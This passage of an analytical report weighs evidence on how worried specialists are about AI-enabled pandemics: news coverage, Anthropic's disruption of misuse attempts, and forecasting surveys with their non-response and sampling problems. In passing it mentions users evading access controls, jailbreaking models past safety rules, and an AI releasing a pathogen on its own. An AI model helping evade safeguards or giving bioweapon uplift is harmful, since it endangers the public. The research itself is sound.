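Pappas interviewed a wider group for *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, also in Scientific American. The law professor Doni Bloomfield urged great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex organisms. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, said that rules for laboratories and dangerous pathogens already exist, and that the difficulty is connecting them to design work done on a computer. Allison Berke of RAND did not know how fast the capability would grow, and doubted that anyone did. She asked whether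 full capability would be six months or a year away once a model showed the first signs of being able to design viruses. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science said policymakers also fear that overregulation would stop useful research.

Everyone Pappas quoted took the subject seriously, which is decent evidence that biosecurity researchers share a concern about design tools. It is weaker evidence about virologists, because those quoted were a lawyer and several people who work on biosecurity or AI policy, and none was a practising virologist.

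The same coverage included considerable doubt about what the experiment meant. Pappas reported that the new viruses were more than 90% similar to natural ones. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told Zimmer that they were not radically new, although he was impressed that they were as robust as natural viruses. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, states that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. Its writer still considered the result significant because AI can now help design a complete viral genome.

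Some of the coverage also blurred the distinction between large language models and biological design tools. Kovac called the models large language models, and Zimmer compared Evo to ChatGPT. The comparison is fair as engineering, because both learn to predict what comes next in a sequence. But Evo learned from DNA and cannot guide a beginner through anything. It is a biological design tool, so the August alarm should count as alarm about design tools.

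### Anthropic's five cases

A month later, on 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential attempts to use its large language models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that two cases involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study it. Anthropic stressed that intent was hard to determine. It took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were linked to significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that they routinely evaded its access controls. It explicitly did not take them as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude.

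These users were far more capable than the amateur usually imagined in discussions of AI-enabled pandemics. Someone doing gain-of-function work already has training, and may have a laboratory and government support. The disclosure therefore supports concern about LLMs helping skilled people, but provides very little evidence about beginners.

Katelyn Jetelina, the epidemiologist whose newsletter Portside reprinted, described the cases more strongly than Anthropic had, writing that some people were, unsurprisingly, already trying to use AI to do harm. But she qualified this, explaining that AI had sped up only the knowledge part of the work and that someone would still have to grow, modify and handle the pathogens. She also listed as an open question whether a truly novel engineered pathogen would be more dangerous than a natural one.

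Jason Kaelber would be just as hard to classify. He works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how natural viruses jump between species, so he is one of the few people in the 2026 debate with research experience in both fields. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), he rejected both the "AI doomer" idea of an unstoppable supervirus and the view that AI adds nothing. He argued that design tools already outperform experts at some tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. But he thought the tools could not invent a virus from nothing, and that anyone making one would still need supplies that only the biology industry provides.

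He takes the tools seriously because their success rates have risen. He said that about one in 1,000 proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. If designs succeed or fail independently, a team would expect to test about 1,000 designs for each success at the old rate and about two at the new one, so work that once needed a large organisation could come within reach of a small team. The improvement may not carry over fully to viruses, because they are much more complicated than single proteins and Evo's 6% came from a tiny, thoroughly studied virus after heavy filtering.

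Kaelber did not think chatbots were the key tools, and he doubted that slowing the most advanced general models would do much to prevent biological threats. He thought the best defence was the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses. He shares the worry about AI in general, but he is closer to the sceptics on the LLM scenario that prompts much of the concern in AI-safety circles.

He considered two biologists, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, too dismissive, but granted that both were AI experts with experience of designing viruses. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Wilke's essay at length and with approval. Wilke accepted that someone might one day kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent, but he was quite confident that an attack killing millions was not worth worrying about for at least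 a few decades. He argued that viruses generally face a trade-off between lethality and ease of spread, and that AI could not find a way around it without extensive and expensive experiments that nobody has done.

The trade-off is a good argument against the possibility of a virus that ends civilisation, but a weaker one against a virus like the one that caused COVID-19. Wilke described that virus as close to ideal for causing death and illness worldwide, because most infections were mild enough for people to keep spreading it. He doubted that an AI-designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19 did, but one that did as much could still kill millions, far more than the 100,000 deaths in the 2025 survey's definition of a human-caused epidemic. His reassurance therefore depends on his other claim, that designing such a virus with AI is virtually impossible. Kaelber, who like Wilke knows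 how to engineer viruses, disagrees with that claim.

Some of the experts cited in news coverage were not experts on biology. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting for the news site Semafor, cited two people, a Google DeepMind researcher and an AI-safety expert.

### How many separate voices

The five institutional documents, the journal article and the commentary in *Science* are not seven separate judgements, because some of the same people were involved in several of them.

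| Person | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Tom Inglesby | Signed the NTI statement, co-wrote the *Science* commentary, told Axios that the most powerful AI models need review for national security risks |
| Steph Guerra | Signed the NTI statement, co-wrote the article by Wang and colleagues, wrote an opinion piece on the new viruses |
| George Church, Le Cong and Mengdi Wang | Signed the NTI statement, co-wrote the article by Wang and colleagues |
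| Beth Cameron | Signed the NTI statement, co-wrote *Deterrence by Resilience* |
| David Relman | Signed the NTI statement, advised on *Deterrence by Resilience* |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the NTI statement, led the International AI Safety Report |

The documents do not independently confirm each other, because organisers naturally invite the same few people who understand both fields.

Some of the bodies also had reasons to favour the topic. NTI and the Johns Hopkins centre have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense exists to press for stronger biodefence, so it was unlikely to say that a new technology made biodefence less urgent. In its favour, the Commission already had 15 technology priorities and could have left AI off the list.

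A larger problem is that none of these documents shows what share of specialists agree with it. Suppose 4,000 people in the world know enough to judge the question. NTI's 43 signatories would then be about 1% of them, and the list could look the same whether 5% or 95% of the others agreed. NTI invites readers who want to add their names to get in touch, but it doesn't list people who read the statement and disagreed.

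Panels are slightly better evidence than open letters, because a sceptic can take part without endorsing the conclusion. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable did not have to agree with its report, and the National Academies try to choose committees with a balance of views. These two bodies produced the more cautious documents, which may be because open letters attract people who are already alarmed. A simpler explanation is that specialists may have become more worried over time. The National Academies reported in March 2025 and the roundtable met that June, while the commission and the Harvard group published in the summer of 2026, after more than a year of rapid AI progress.

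Unlike letters and panels, a professional society of virologists or biosafety officers has a membership list, so it could ballot everyone and report how many voted each way and how many didn't vote. A statement from its leaders alone would be less useful, since a committee of a dozen people can write one without consulting the members.

If "fringe" means that no serious person outside AI-safety circles holds the view, then the worry is not fringe, because Lander, Jha, Church and Tomori made their reputations outside those circles. But none of these documents shows what share of specialists is worried, so they don't refute the sceptics' more careful claim that most specialists do not share the worry.

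In September, Bettelheim and Owens reported on a poll in which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had questioned over 100 experts on national security. In it, 70% thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The respondents thought the main threat was AI helping less-skilled attackers and states, and they worried more about biology capable of causing a pandemic than about chemical attacks. A large majority of this group therefore shares something close to the worry in its LLM form. However, the 70% combines people who see the risk now with people who expect it soon, and "meaningfully increases" could describe a rise from a very low level. The respondents were also specialists in national security, and many of them may know little virology.

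## The 2025 forecasting survey of 46 experts

According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute asked for numbers. Without them, two people could agree that AI "meaningfully" increases the risk of a bioweapon when one has in mind a chance of one in ten and the other one in a million.

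The results came out in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Its 13 authors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasters famous, and Luca Righetti, who built the separate model of lone attackers. The organisers' short summary for general readers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the study as the largest ever of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of bioweapons. It had only 46 participants, but hardly anyone had surveyed experts on this before.

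### Who took part

To find experts, the organisers approached faculty at top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity, and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity.

The workshops are the obvious weak point, because someone who gives up a day or two to discuss AI and biological weapons probably finds the subject more important than the average biologist does. Sceptics go to such meetings too, as the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable showed, but a virologist who thinks the whole topic is silly is likely to stay away. The laboratory faculty were not selected this way, so the survey is better evidence of what specialists in general think if many of the 46 came from laboratories rather than workshops.

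Of the 46 experts, 27 (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology, which means hands-on work with cells, microbes and chemicals. Another 11 (24%) reported expertise in biosecurity only, and eight (17%) in wet-lab biology only. About three-quarters of the group therefore reported wet-lab expertise, which gives them some basis for judging how experiments go wrong. This partly answers Olvera's complaint that people with laboratory experience are missing from the debate.

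But 38 of the 46 also claimed expertise in biosecurity, so they differ greatly from the life scientists whom Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed, few of whom had any training on deliberate misuse. "Wet-lab biology" is also a broad label that covers people who study yeast or plants. Most of the experts (78%) had a doctorate, and the most common fields of study were some branch of biology (46%) and medicine (26%). The survey is good evidence about biologists who already think about biosecurity, but much weaker evidence about virologists.

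The institute invited the superforecasters because they had done well in tournaments on geopolitics. They presumably knew less about viruses than the experts, but they had far more practice at assigning probabilities to events.

### What the survey asked

Every participant first estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. "Human-caused" includes accidents, so a leak from a vaccine laboratory would count, as would a terrorist attack. This estimate, the baseline, covers all such risks together, and AI may account for very little of it.

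The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which LLMs had reached a specified level of ability. For each one, they assumed that someone had tested the models in the first quarter of 2026 and got a particular result, then estimated the chance of an epidemic in 2028. Some further questions added safeguards to the scenario. Comparing an expert's estimates with and without the assumed test result gives a rough idea of how much risk the expert thinks AI would add.

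This is a sensible way to question people who know about viruses but not about AI. A virologist who has never used a chatbot can say how much it would matter if LLMs could troubleshoot experiments, even though she can't say when they will be able to.

The method's weakness is that assuming AI has one ability also gives experts evidence about its other abilities. Suppose an expert expects LLMs to match teams of virologists some time in the 2030s, but for the survey she must assume that they do so in early 2026. She could reasonably infer that AI is improving much faster than she thought, and that by 2028 it will be able to do other worrying things as well. Her forecast then reflects all of this rather than just the effect of the ability in the question, so a reader who treats it as a causal estimate of how much risk that ability adds will probably overestimate the ability's effect.

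### The Virology Capabilities Test

One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's troubleshooting exam for AI models. Each question describes a virology experiment, sometimes with images, and the model has to work out what has gone wrong or what to do next. Beginners often have no idea why an experiment failed, and Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the survey, told TIME that safety experts had long seen the difficulty of troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorist groups.

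The survey's threshold was an LLM doing at least as well on the test as the best of five teams of virologists. This differs from the better-known comparison, in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of individual specialists. After the experts had said that an LLM reaching this threshold would raise the risk a good deal, the institute and SecureBio ran a "baselining" study, which measures how well people do so that the model's score can be compared with theirs. As of April 2025, o3 had already matched the top team, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

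*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the view of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that this test is considerably more informative about biological risk than other benchmarks because it targets tacit knowledge. That seems right as a comparison with other benchmarks, but a written question can only test the tacit knowledge that a colleague could put into words. It doesn't measure whether someone given the right advice could carry it out at the bench, or whether they would recognise the problem well enough to describe it to the model.

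### What the experts forecast

All the figures in this table are medians for the 46 experts.

| Assumption | Chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, plus safeguards on LLMs and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

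The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is the survey's best-known result, and some of the other scenarios produced increases of about the same size. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be 3% at 0.3% a year and 14% at 1.5% a year. These decade figures are extrapolations, because the experts forecast the risk only for 2028.

The second and third rows show an odd result. The median forecast is slightly lower when half of all non-experts can make a living virus with AI's help than when an AI system has done well in an exam, even though making a virus is a much more direct step towards an attack. Perhaps the experts thought that a model able to beat virologists would also help skilled people, who are more dangerous than beginners. They may also have taken every scenario as a sign that AI was advancing quickly and raised their forecasts by a similar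 amount each time. With so few respondents, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point may just be noise. The survey is better evidence that experts expect more capable LLMs to increase the risk than it is about which capability matters most.

The last row includes two groups of safeguards. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA to order to check both their customers and the sequences those customers order. The median expert thought that the two groups together would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes almost nine-tenths of the increase.

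The 0.4% in the study's abstract is for the influenza scenario, though a reader could easily mistake it for the earlier 1.5% figure reduced by safeguards. It also assumes that governments have passed the necessary laws and that companies obey them. TIME reported in 2025 that companies had no legal duty to screen the sequences they made.

Screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI. The experts may have taken this into account, so part of the improvement may come from reducing the risk that exists without AI rather than the risk AI adds. Either way, they thought the danger added by AI was real and that fairly ordinary regulation could deal with most of it.

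### From a percentage to a number of deaths

A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a rise of 1.2 percentage points, which sounds tiny. Multiplying the added probability by the number of people an epidemic would kill gives the expected deaths, an average over many possible versions of the same year. The survey counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so the increase comes to at least

0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year.

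The same calculation gives a baseline of at least 300. Even at the higher risk, the actual number in 2028 would very likely be zero, with a small chance that it would be enormous.

The figure of 1,200 expected deaths a year is a minimum, because it assumes that every epidemic kills just enough people to meet the definition. If the average toll were a million, the same rise in probability would mean 12,000 expected deaths a year. With the average of 2.5 million that Righetti assumed in his own model, it would mean 30,000. He also noted that forecasters, especially subject-matter experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths far less likely than the history of natural epidemics would suggest. He wondered whether this was because a virus capable of killing that many people is much harder to design on purpose.

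Whether an estimate of 1,200 expected deaths a year counts as "concern" is a matter of judgement. Righetti described his own estimate of about 2,000 deaths a year from lone attackers as much below other public health priorities. An epidemiologist could accept every median estimate in the table and still prefer spending on malaria.

### The disagreement that a median hides

Half the group gave an answer above the median and half gave one below it, but the median doesn't show how far above or below. It also doesn't show what share of the field holds a view, so "the median expert expects a fivefold increase" doesn't imply that "most experts expect a fivefold increase". The following invented set of 46 answers produces exactly the published medians.

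| Number of experts | Baseline | If LLMs match the top team |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 22 | 5% | 5% |

In this made-up group, 44 of the 46 experts think the AI result would make no difference. Half of those 44 think the danger is negligible either way, and the other half think it is already severe. The real answers almost certainly looked nothing like this, and the medians are equally consistent with all 46 experts forecasting an increase. But the medians alone aren't enough to tell how many did, and calling the worry a majority view, even among the respondents, would require that number.

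In a later survey by the same institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked nearly the same question of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The definition was slightly broader, because an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage also counted. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the participants answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more. The first group expected such an outbreak no more than once in 20,000 years at the current risk, and the second at least once a century. Because these estimates differ by a factor of at least 200, it is hard to say that the participants share a level of concern, despite the single median.

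Righetti found the same thing on a smaller scale. He asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his model and give a range for each quantity in it that they were 90% sure contained the truth. In several cases, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap, so each was at least 90% sure that the truth lay outside the other's range. The group's medians were still close to his own. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read his draft and reasoning before they answered, and the Forecasting Research Institute had recommended the superforecasters to him for their high-quality answers in the 2025 survey.

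One question in the survey work behind Righetti's model asked whether a design that could credibly start an epidemic already exists. Both experts and superforecasters tended towards a confident yes or a confident no, and when answers split this way, the median can be a value that hardly anyone believes. Righetti gave the results little weight. He suspected that the question's wording partly caused the split. Some people who gave more than 95% had cited past pandemic viruses such as the one behind COVID-19, which would not necessarily cause a new pandemic now that so many people have some immunity.

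### "Five times more likely"

TIME's report was headlined "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had forecast the risk if LLMs matched the best virologists, not the risk from today's AI. Other researchers then found that an LLM had matched them. The headline follows from these two results if the experts would have stood by their forecast once the condition was met.

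The experts may not have expected LLMs to pass the test by early 2026. A forecaster who held both median views would put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if LLMs pass by then. Her overall forecast has to average over the futures in which they pass and those in which they don't. If she thought a pass was 20% likely, those futures alone would contribute 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, leaving nothing for the rest. To be consistent, she must think a pass is at most 20% likely, so she would be surprised to learn that it has happened.

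After this surprise, she may conclude that AI is more dangerous than she thought and move to 1.5%, as she said she would. Or she may decide that the test was easier, or less closely related to real laboratory work, than she had assumed when she answered. A chess player in the 1970s might have said that a computer would have to be generally intelligent to beat the world champion. When a computer did win, most people concluded instead that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

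Parry and colleagues' survey is some evidence that forecasters took the second route. The institute began work on it after August 2025, several months after o3 had matched the top team, yet the survey's median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. If specialists had applied the earlier conditional forecast, the median should have been nearer 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the later group was different and included more superforecasters. Some of its members may also not have heard about the test result, and others may have thought that the AI companies' new safeguards had offset it.

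The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. That would be a much better test, because it would compare each expert's new estimate with their earlier one. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, made a weaker claim than the headline, saying only that near-future AI systems might make such an epidemic appreciably more likely.

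### The people who didn't answer

The survey's most serious weakness as a guide to opinion is that so few people completed it. The organisers invited about 1,500 people, according to a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, so the 46 who finished were about 3% of those invited. The likely reason, also described in the post, is that the organisers told people to expect 5 to 15 hours of work.

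The survey did not ask respondents whether they were concerned about AI-enabled pandemics, so calculating the possible effect of non-response requires an assumption. The example here assumes, purely for illustration, that 80% of respondents (37 of the 46) were concerned, and considers what the share could be among all 1,500.

If none of the 1,454 people who did not finish were concerned, it would be 37 out of 1,500, or 2.5%. If all of them were, it would be 1,491 out of 1,500, or 99.4%. Without some further assumption about the missing people, nothing in the data can narrow that range. Its width depends only on the response rate. When a fraction r of those invited respond, and a share p of the respondents are concerned, the true share lies between

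rp and rp + (1 − r).

Because r is about 3%, the lowest and highest possible shares are about 97 percentage points apart, however the respondents answered. Even if all 46 had been worried, the lowest possible share would have been only about 3%.

Neither extreme is plausible, so the estimate depends on k, the ratio of the participation rate among concerned people to the rate among everyone else invited. If 80% of respondents are concerned, the odds of concern among them are 4 to 1. The selection formula from earlier in the report divides those odds by k to give the odds among everyone the institute invited.

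| How many times as likely concerned people were to respond (k) | True share concerned, if 80% of respondents were |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 36 | 10% |

If concerned experts were five times as likely to finish the survey (k = 5), they could be a large majority of respondents but a minority of those invited. About 667 of the 1,500 invited would be concerned, and 5.5% of them would have finished the survey, compared with 1.1% of the other 833. These response rates are unremarkable, since almost everyone in both groups would have declined. Someone who regards chatbot-assisted pandemics as science fiction could plausibly be five times less willing to spend two days forecasting them.

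The last row, in which only a tenth of those invited share the worry, is harder to believe. It requires a quarter of the 150 concerned experts to have completed a survey of up to 15 hours, while fewer than 1% of the others did. That could happen if the workshop attendees were very keen and everybody else ignored the email, but the difference in response rates would have to be much larger than the one needed to put concerned experts in the minority. If something like 80% of respondents were concerned, the non-response makes it quite plausible that most specialists don't share the worry, but it is still rather implausible that hardly any do.

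The 1,500 people invited were those the organisers could find through their four routes, not the whole field. If the invitation lists over-represented concerned people, that bias would add to the bias among those who responded, and even a perfect response rate would not have removed it.

Chance matters too. Even if the institute had drawn 46 names by lottery and every one of them had responded, a small sample can differ from the group it came from. For a view that half the group holds, the usual 95% margin of error is

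1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 46) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points either way. A survey that found 50% would be compatible with anything from 36% to 64%. For the eight experts with a background in wet-lab biology only, who may be the nearest thing in the survey to ordinary bench scientists, the same formula gives about 35 points, so their answers could hardly show whether such people differ from biosecurity specialists. The chart of results in the institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* memo includes confidence intervals around the medians, but intervals of this kind cover only the luck of the draw. They don't allow for the 97% who are missing.

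### Reasons to give the survey more credit

A low response rate makes it possible that the respondents were unusual, but does not prove it. The best explanation for the 3% rate may be that the survey took 15 hours. A professor with grant deadlines will probably decline a task of that length whether or not she worries about engineered viruses. If lack of time kept almost everybody away, regardless of opinion, k would be close to 1 and the 46 would be a small but fairly representative sample of those invited. The Forum post that criticised the response rate also described this survey's recruitment as far less biased than that of the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk.

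The long questionnaire also had an advantage over a two-minute poll, which collects first impressions. People who spend a day on their forecasts have to think about who might start an epidemic and what would stop them.

The strongest evidence in the survey's favour is that the superforecasters' estimates were similar to the experts'. The institute chose the superforecasters for their record in geopolitical tournaments, so few of them can have taken part because they had built a career on biological risk. If the experts' estimates were high only because alarmed specialists had volunteered, the superforecasters' estimates should have been noticeably lower, unless a second bias of about the same size had raised them too.

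Such a bias is possible, because superforecasters who agree to spend many hours on bioweapons may also be unusually interested in them. Since they aren't virologists, they probably read what biosecurity experts have written and may have adopted their conclusions. Agreement between the two groups is evidence against the theory that professional self-interest or alarm produced the forecasts, but it doesn't show what the virologists who were invited but didn't take part think.

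The respondents' baseline estimate for 2028, a one in 333 chance of a man-made epidemic, is also lower than alarmists would be likely to give. They seem to think the present danger is small but can see how it might grow, much like the imagined influenza virologist.

A short, cheap follow-up could reduce the uncertainty. The institute could ask 100 of the 1,454 people, chosen at random, one two-minute question, such as whether better LLMs would substantially increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic. It could ask the original 46 the same question. If 60 of the 100 replied, the range of possible shares who agree would shrink from 97 points to about 39, plus a margin for sampling error. That is still wide, but it would probably be enough to tell a fringe view from a common one.

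## Smaller surveys, interviews and the comparison with AI researchers

Researchers have also questioned smaller groups of specialists, and one of these studies had a far higher response rate than the 2025 survey. Sabra and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. They contacted 25 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Thirteen gave interviews in February 2024, and 12 of them then answered the questionnaires. The researchers kept each questionnaire to 15 or 20 minutes, which probably helped the response rate.

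With answers from 12 of 25 people, the share of the 25 who hold a given view can lie anywhere in a range 52 percentage points wide, compared with 97 points for the 2025 survey. That range is much narrower, but it covers only those 25, who may not be typical of the field. Sabra's team looked for people with publications and a reputation in the field and then asked them for referrals, and people often recommend colleagues who think as they do.

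### A panel that worried most about nature

The researchers asked the panel how concerned it was about five kinds of outbreak. They turned the answers into points and added them up, so a higher score means more concern. The last column shows each score divided by 12.

| Kind of outbreak | Total points | Points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreak | 54 | 4.5 |
| Accidental release of a natural pathogen | 42 | 3.5 |
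| Deliberate release of a natural pathogen | 39 | 3.3 |
| Accidental release of a modified pathogen | 39 | 3.3 |
| Deliberate release of a modified pathogen | 31 | 2.6 |

Of the five, the deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen is the closest to what AI-safety circles fear, and it ranked last. The summary in the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post leaves out the order of the scores, which makes the study seem to support the worry more than it does.

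Sabra and colleagues call the scores a ranking, but the total is slightly odd for one. If 12 people had each put five items in strict order, with five points for the top item and one for the bottom, each person would have given out 15 points, for a total of 180. The published scores add up to 205, which isn't a multiple of 15, so no number of people ranking this way could have produced them. The scores fit 12 people rating each item separately from one to five, with ties allowed, but the table could also contain a mistake.

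The order is the same whether the scores are rankings or ratings, but its meaning changes. In a strict ranking, someone who is terrified of all five outbreaks still has to put one last. If the scores are ratings, the panel gave the deliberate release of a modified pathogen an average of 2.6 out of 5, a little below the middle of the scale, which would suggest moderate concern, well short of dismissal. Two people moving from the lowest rating to the highest would then be enough to close the gap between the bottom item and the two above it. The gap between the bottom item and natural outbreaks is much harder to attribute to a few respondents, since closing it would take six such people.

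The same panel sounded more worried in other answers. Eleven of the 12 expected synthetic biological weapons to become more relevant than conventional ones within 50 years, and eight of them apparently expected this within ten. The panel also agreed that experts are not aware enough of biological weapons, and that regulation, though adequate in 2024, would not keep up with the science.

These answers don't contradict the scores. Someone can expect modified agents to overtake conventional ones as weapons and still expect influenza to kill far more people than either. It is also somewhat unclear what the eight meant. Sabra and colleagues asked when synthetic agents might become more relevant than conventional ones, but report that these eight placed such agents "within the realm of possibilities" in the next ten years, which is a much weaker claim.

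None of the five items mentions AI. When the researchers asked separately which technologies mattered most for the future of synthetic biology, the panel put AI protein-design tools, machine learning for chemistry and LLMs at the top. But the three advances it thought most likely to cause security problems within ten years were desktop DNA synthesisers, gain-of-function research and synthetic bioregulators, which are laboratory-made versions of molecules that control bodily functions. AI might assist with any of these, but the panel evidently didn't see it as the main source of danger. Since nobody on the panel specialised in AI, this may reflect what they knew best. Sabra and colleagues write that, in hindsight, an expert on AI, especially design tools, might have been an asset.

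An informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford seems to point the other way from the German-speaking panel, which put engineered pathogens at the bottom of its list. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the median participant put the chance that a natural pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.05%, and the chance that an engineered one would at 2%, which is 40 times as high.

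Much of this difference comes from the question. Natural diseases have a long record of killing large numbers of people, so anyone thinking about outbreaks in general has good reason to put them first. They have never come close to killing everyone, so people asked about extinction naturally look for something without precedent. The two groups also differed, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to find such catastrophes plausible. Nobody corrected the Oxford poll for this, and the article reporting it calls the estimates subjective and unreliable.

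### Seven experts and the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in forecasting extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams and the institute, describes the results on biological risk.

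The organisers classed 14 of the 80 as biorisk experts. Seven of them answered the final survey on catastrophic pathogens. They gave about a 1% chance that pathogens of any kind would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The superforecasters put it at 0.012%, lower by a factor of 84.

With only seven respondents, a couple of different volunteers could have moved the median a long way, so the result is weak evidence that specialists are far more worried than intelligent outsiders. The organisers had also kept these questions out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments about deadly pathogens could give someone dangerous ideas. Participants therefore gave their estimates without writing down reasons that others could challenge.

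Recruitment is a bigger problem. The organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and approached organisations that work on existential risk, as well as university departments and laboratories. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams writes that the biorisk experts are "unlikely to be representative of the field". The organisers told a reader that they expected their group to worry more about catastrophes than people at the Global Health Security Conference do, but that they weren't sure what a representative list of biorisk experts would look like.

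The Forum post goes further and says 12 of the 14 were graduate students. The organisers list eight, along with four policy researchers, two doctors, a professor and two people in advisory jobs, a total of 17 because some people had more than one role. The post may have added the policy researchers to the students, but that is a guess. Even with eight students, the panel was rather junior. Its members' specialities matter at least as much as their seniority, and virology was not among those listed. Six members worked on health security, and the rest were spread over technology policy, disease forecasting, computational biology, synthetic biology and bioengineering.

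The biorisk experts and the superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about most of the ways a catastrophe might begin, including laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists. Yet the experts thought extinction was 84 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall forecasts with their forecasts of particular events. That is plausible, because hardly anyone has practice distinguishing a one-in-100 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance when the event has never happened. The experts may also have considered routes the organisers hadn't asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. If these seven people didn't connect their forecasts, the 1% figure is weak evidence of how worried they were. The two groups' similar forecasts of leaks and attacks are probably a better guide, and they don't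 suggest unusual alarm.

Even the estimates of past risk depended on choices about which specialists could reasonably disagree. Some forecasters wanted to count only successful attacks with biological weapons, and others wanted to include failed or suspected ones. Most settled on counting attacks that would have met the question's definition. For most kinds of attack, this gave a historical rate of zero, which left forecasters able to argue for almost any small number.

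Every group in the tournament, however the organisers divided up the experts, ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear weapons as a human-made cause of catastrophe or extinction. So even a group recruited partly through effective altruism did not treat engineered pandemics as the greatest danger. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can learn little about LLMs from its forecasts.

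### Disagreement older than chatbots

Specialists disagreed about biological weapons well before 2022. After the US government paused funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza, officials needed to know how likely it was that anyone would use such research to build a weapon. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) asked specialists questions of this kind and found that their estimates differed widely. Gigi Gronvall, one of the paper's four authors, later helped interview the virologists about AI.

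This older disagreement affects any survey about AI, because a forecast of the risk with AI starts from a forecast of the risk without it. Suppose two specialists both think AI will double the chance of an attack. If one puts the annual chance without AI at 0.01% and the other puts it at 5%, the first will forecast an increase of 0.01 percentage points and the second an increase of 5 points. They will look like a sceptic and an alarmist about AI, although they disagree only about how likely a terrorist attack is without it.

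Interviews can distinguish such opinions better than a single number. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, published in 2024, contains 12 replies from biosecurity experts to a question about whether AI had changed their priorities. The experts included government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers, all at least in mid-career, and some but not all belonged to the effective altruism community. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established, so this isn't a random sample either, but anonymity gave them less reason to be diplomatic.

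A few of the replies are hard to classify, and another reader might move one or two of them.

| Position | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| Worried about both LLMs and design tools | 1 |
| Worried about LLMs, with no comment on design tools | 1 |
| Worried about design tools, but not much or at all about LLMs | 2 |
| Worried about design tools, with no comment on LLMs | 1 |
| Worried about AI in general, without separating the two | 4 |
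| Doubtful about the alarm, but willing to grant some risk | 2 |
| No clear view of how large the risk is | 1 |

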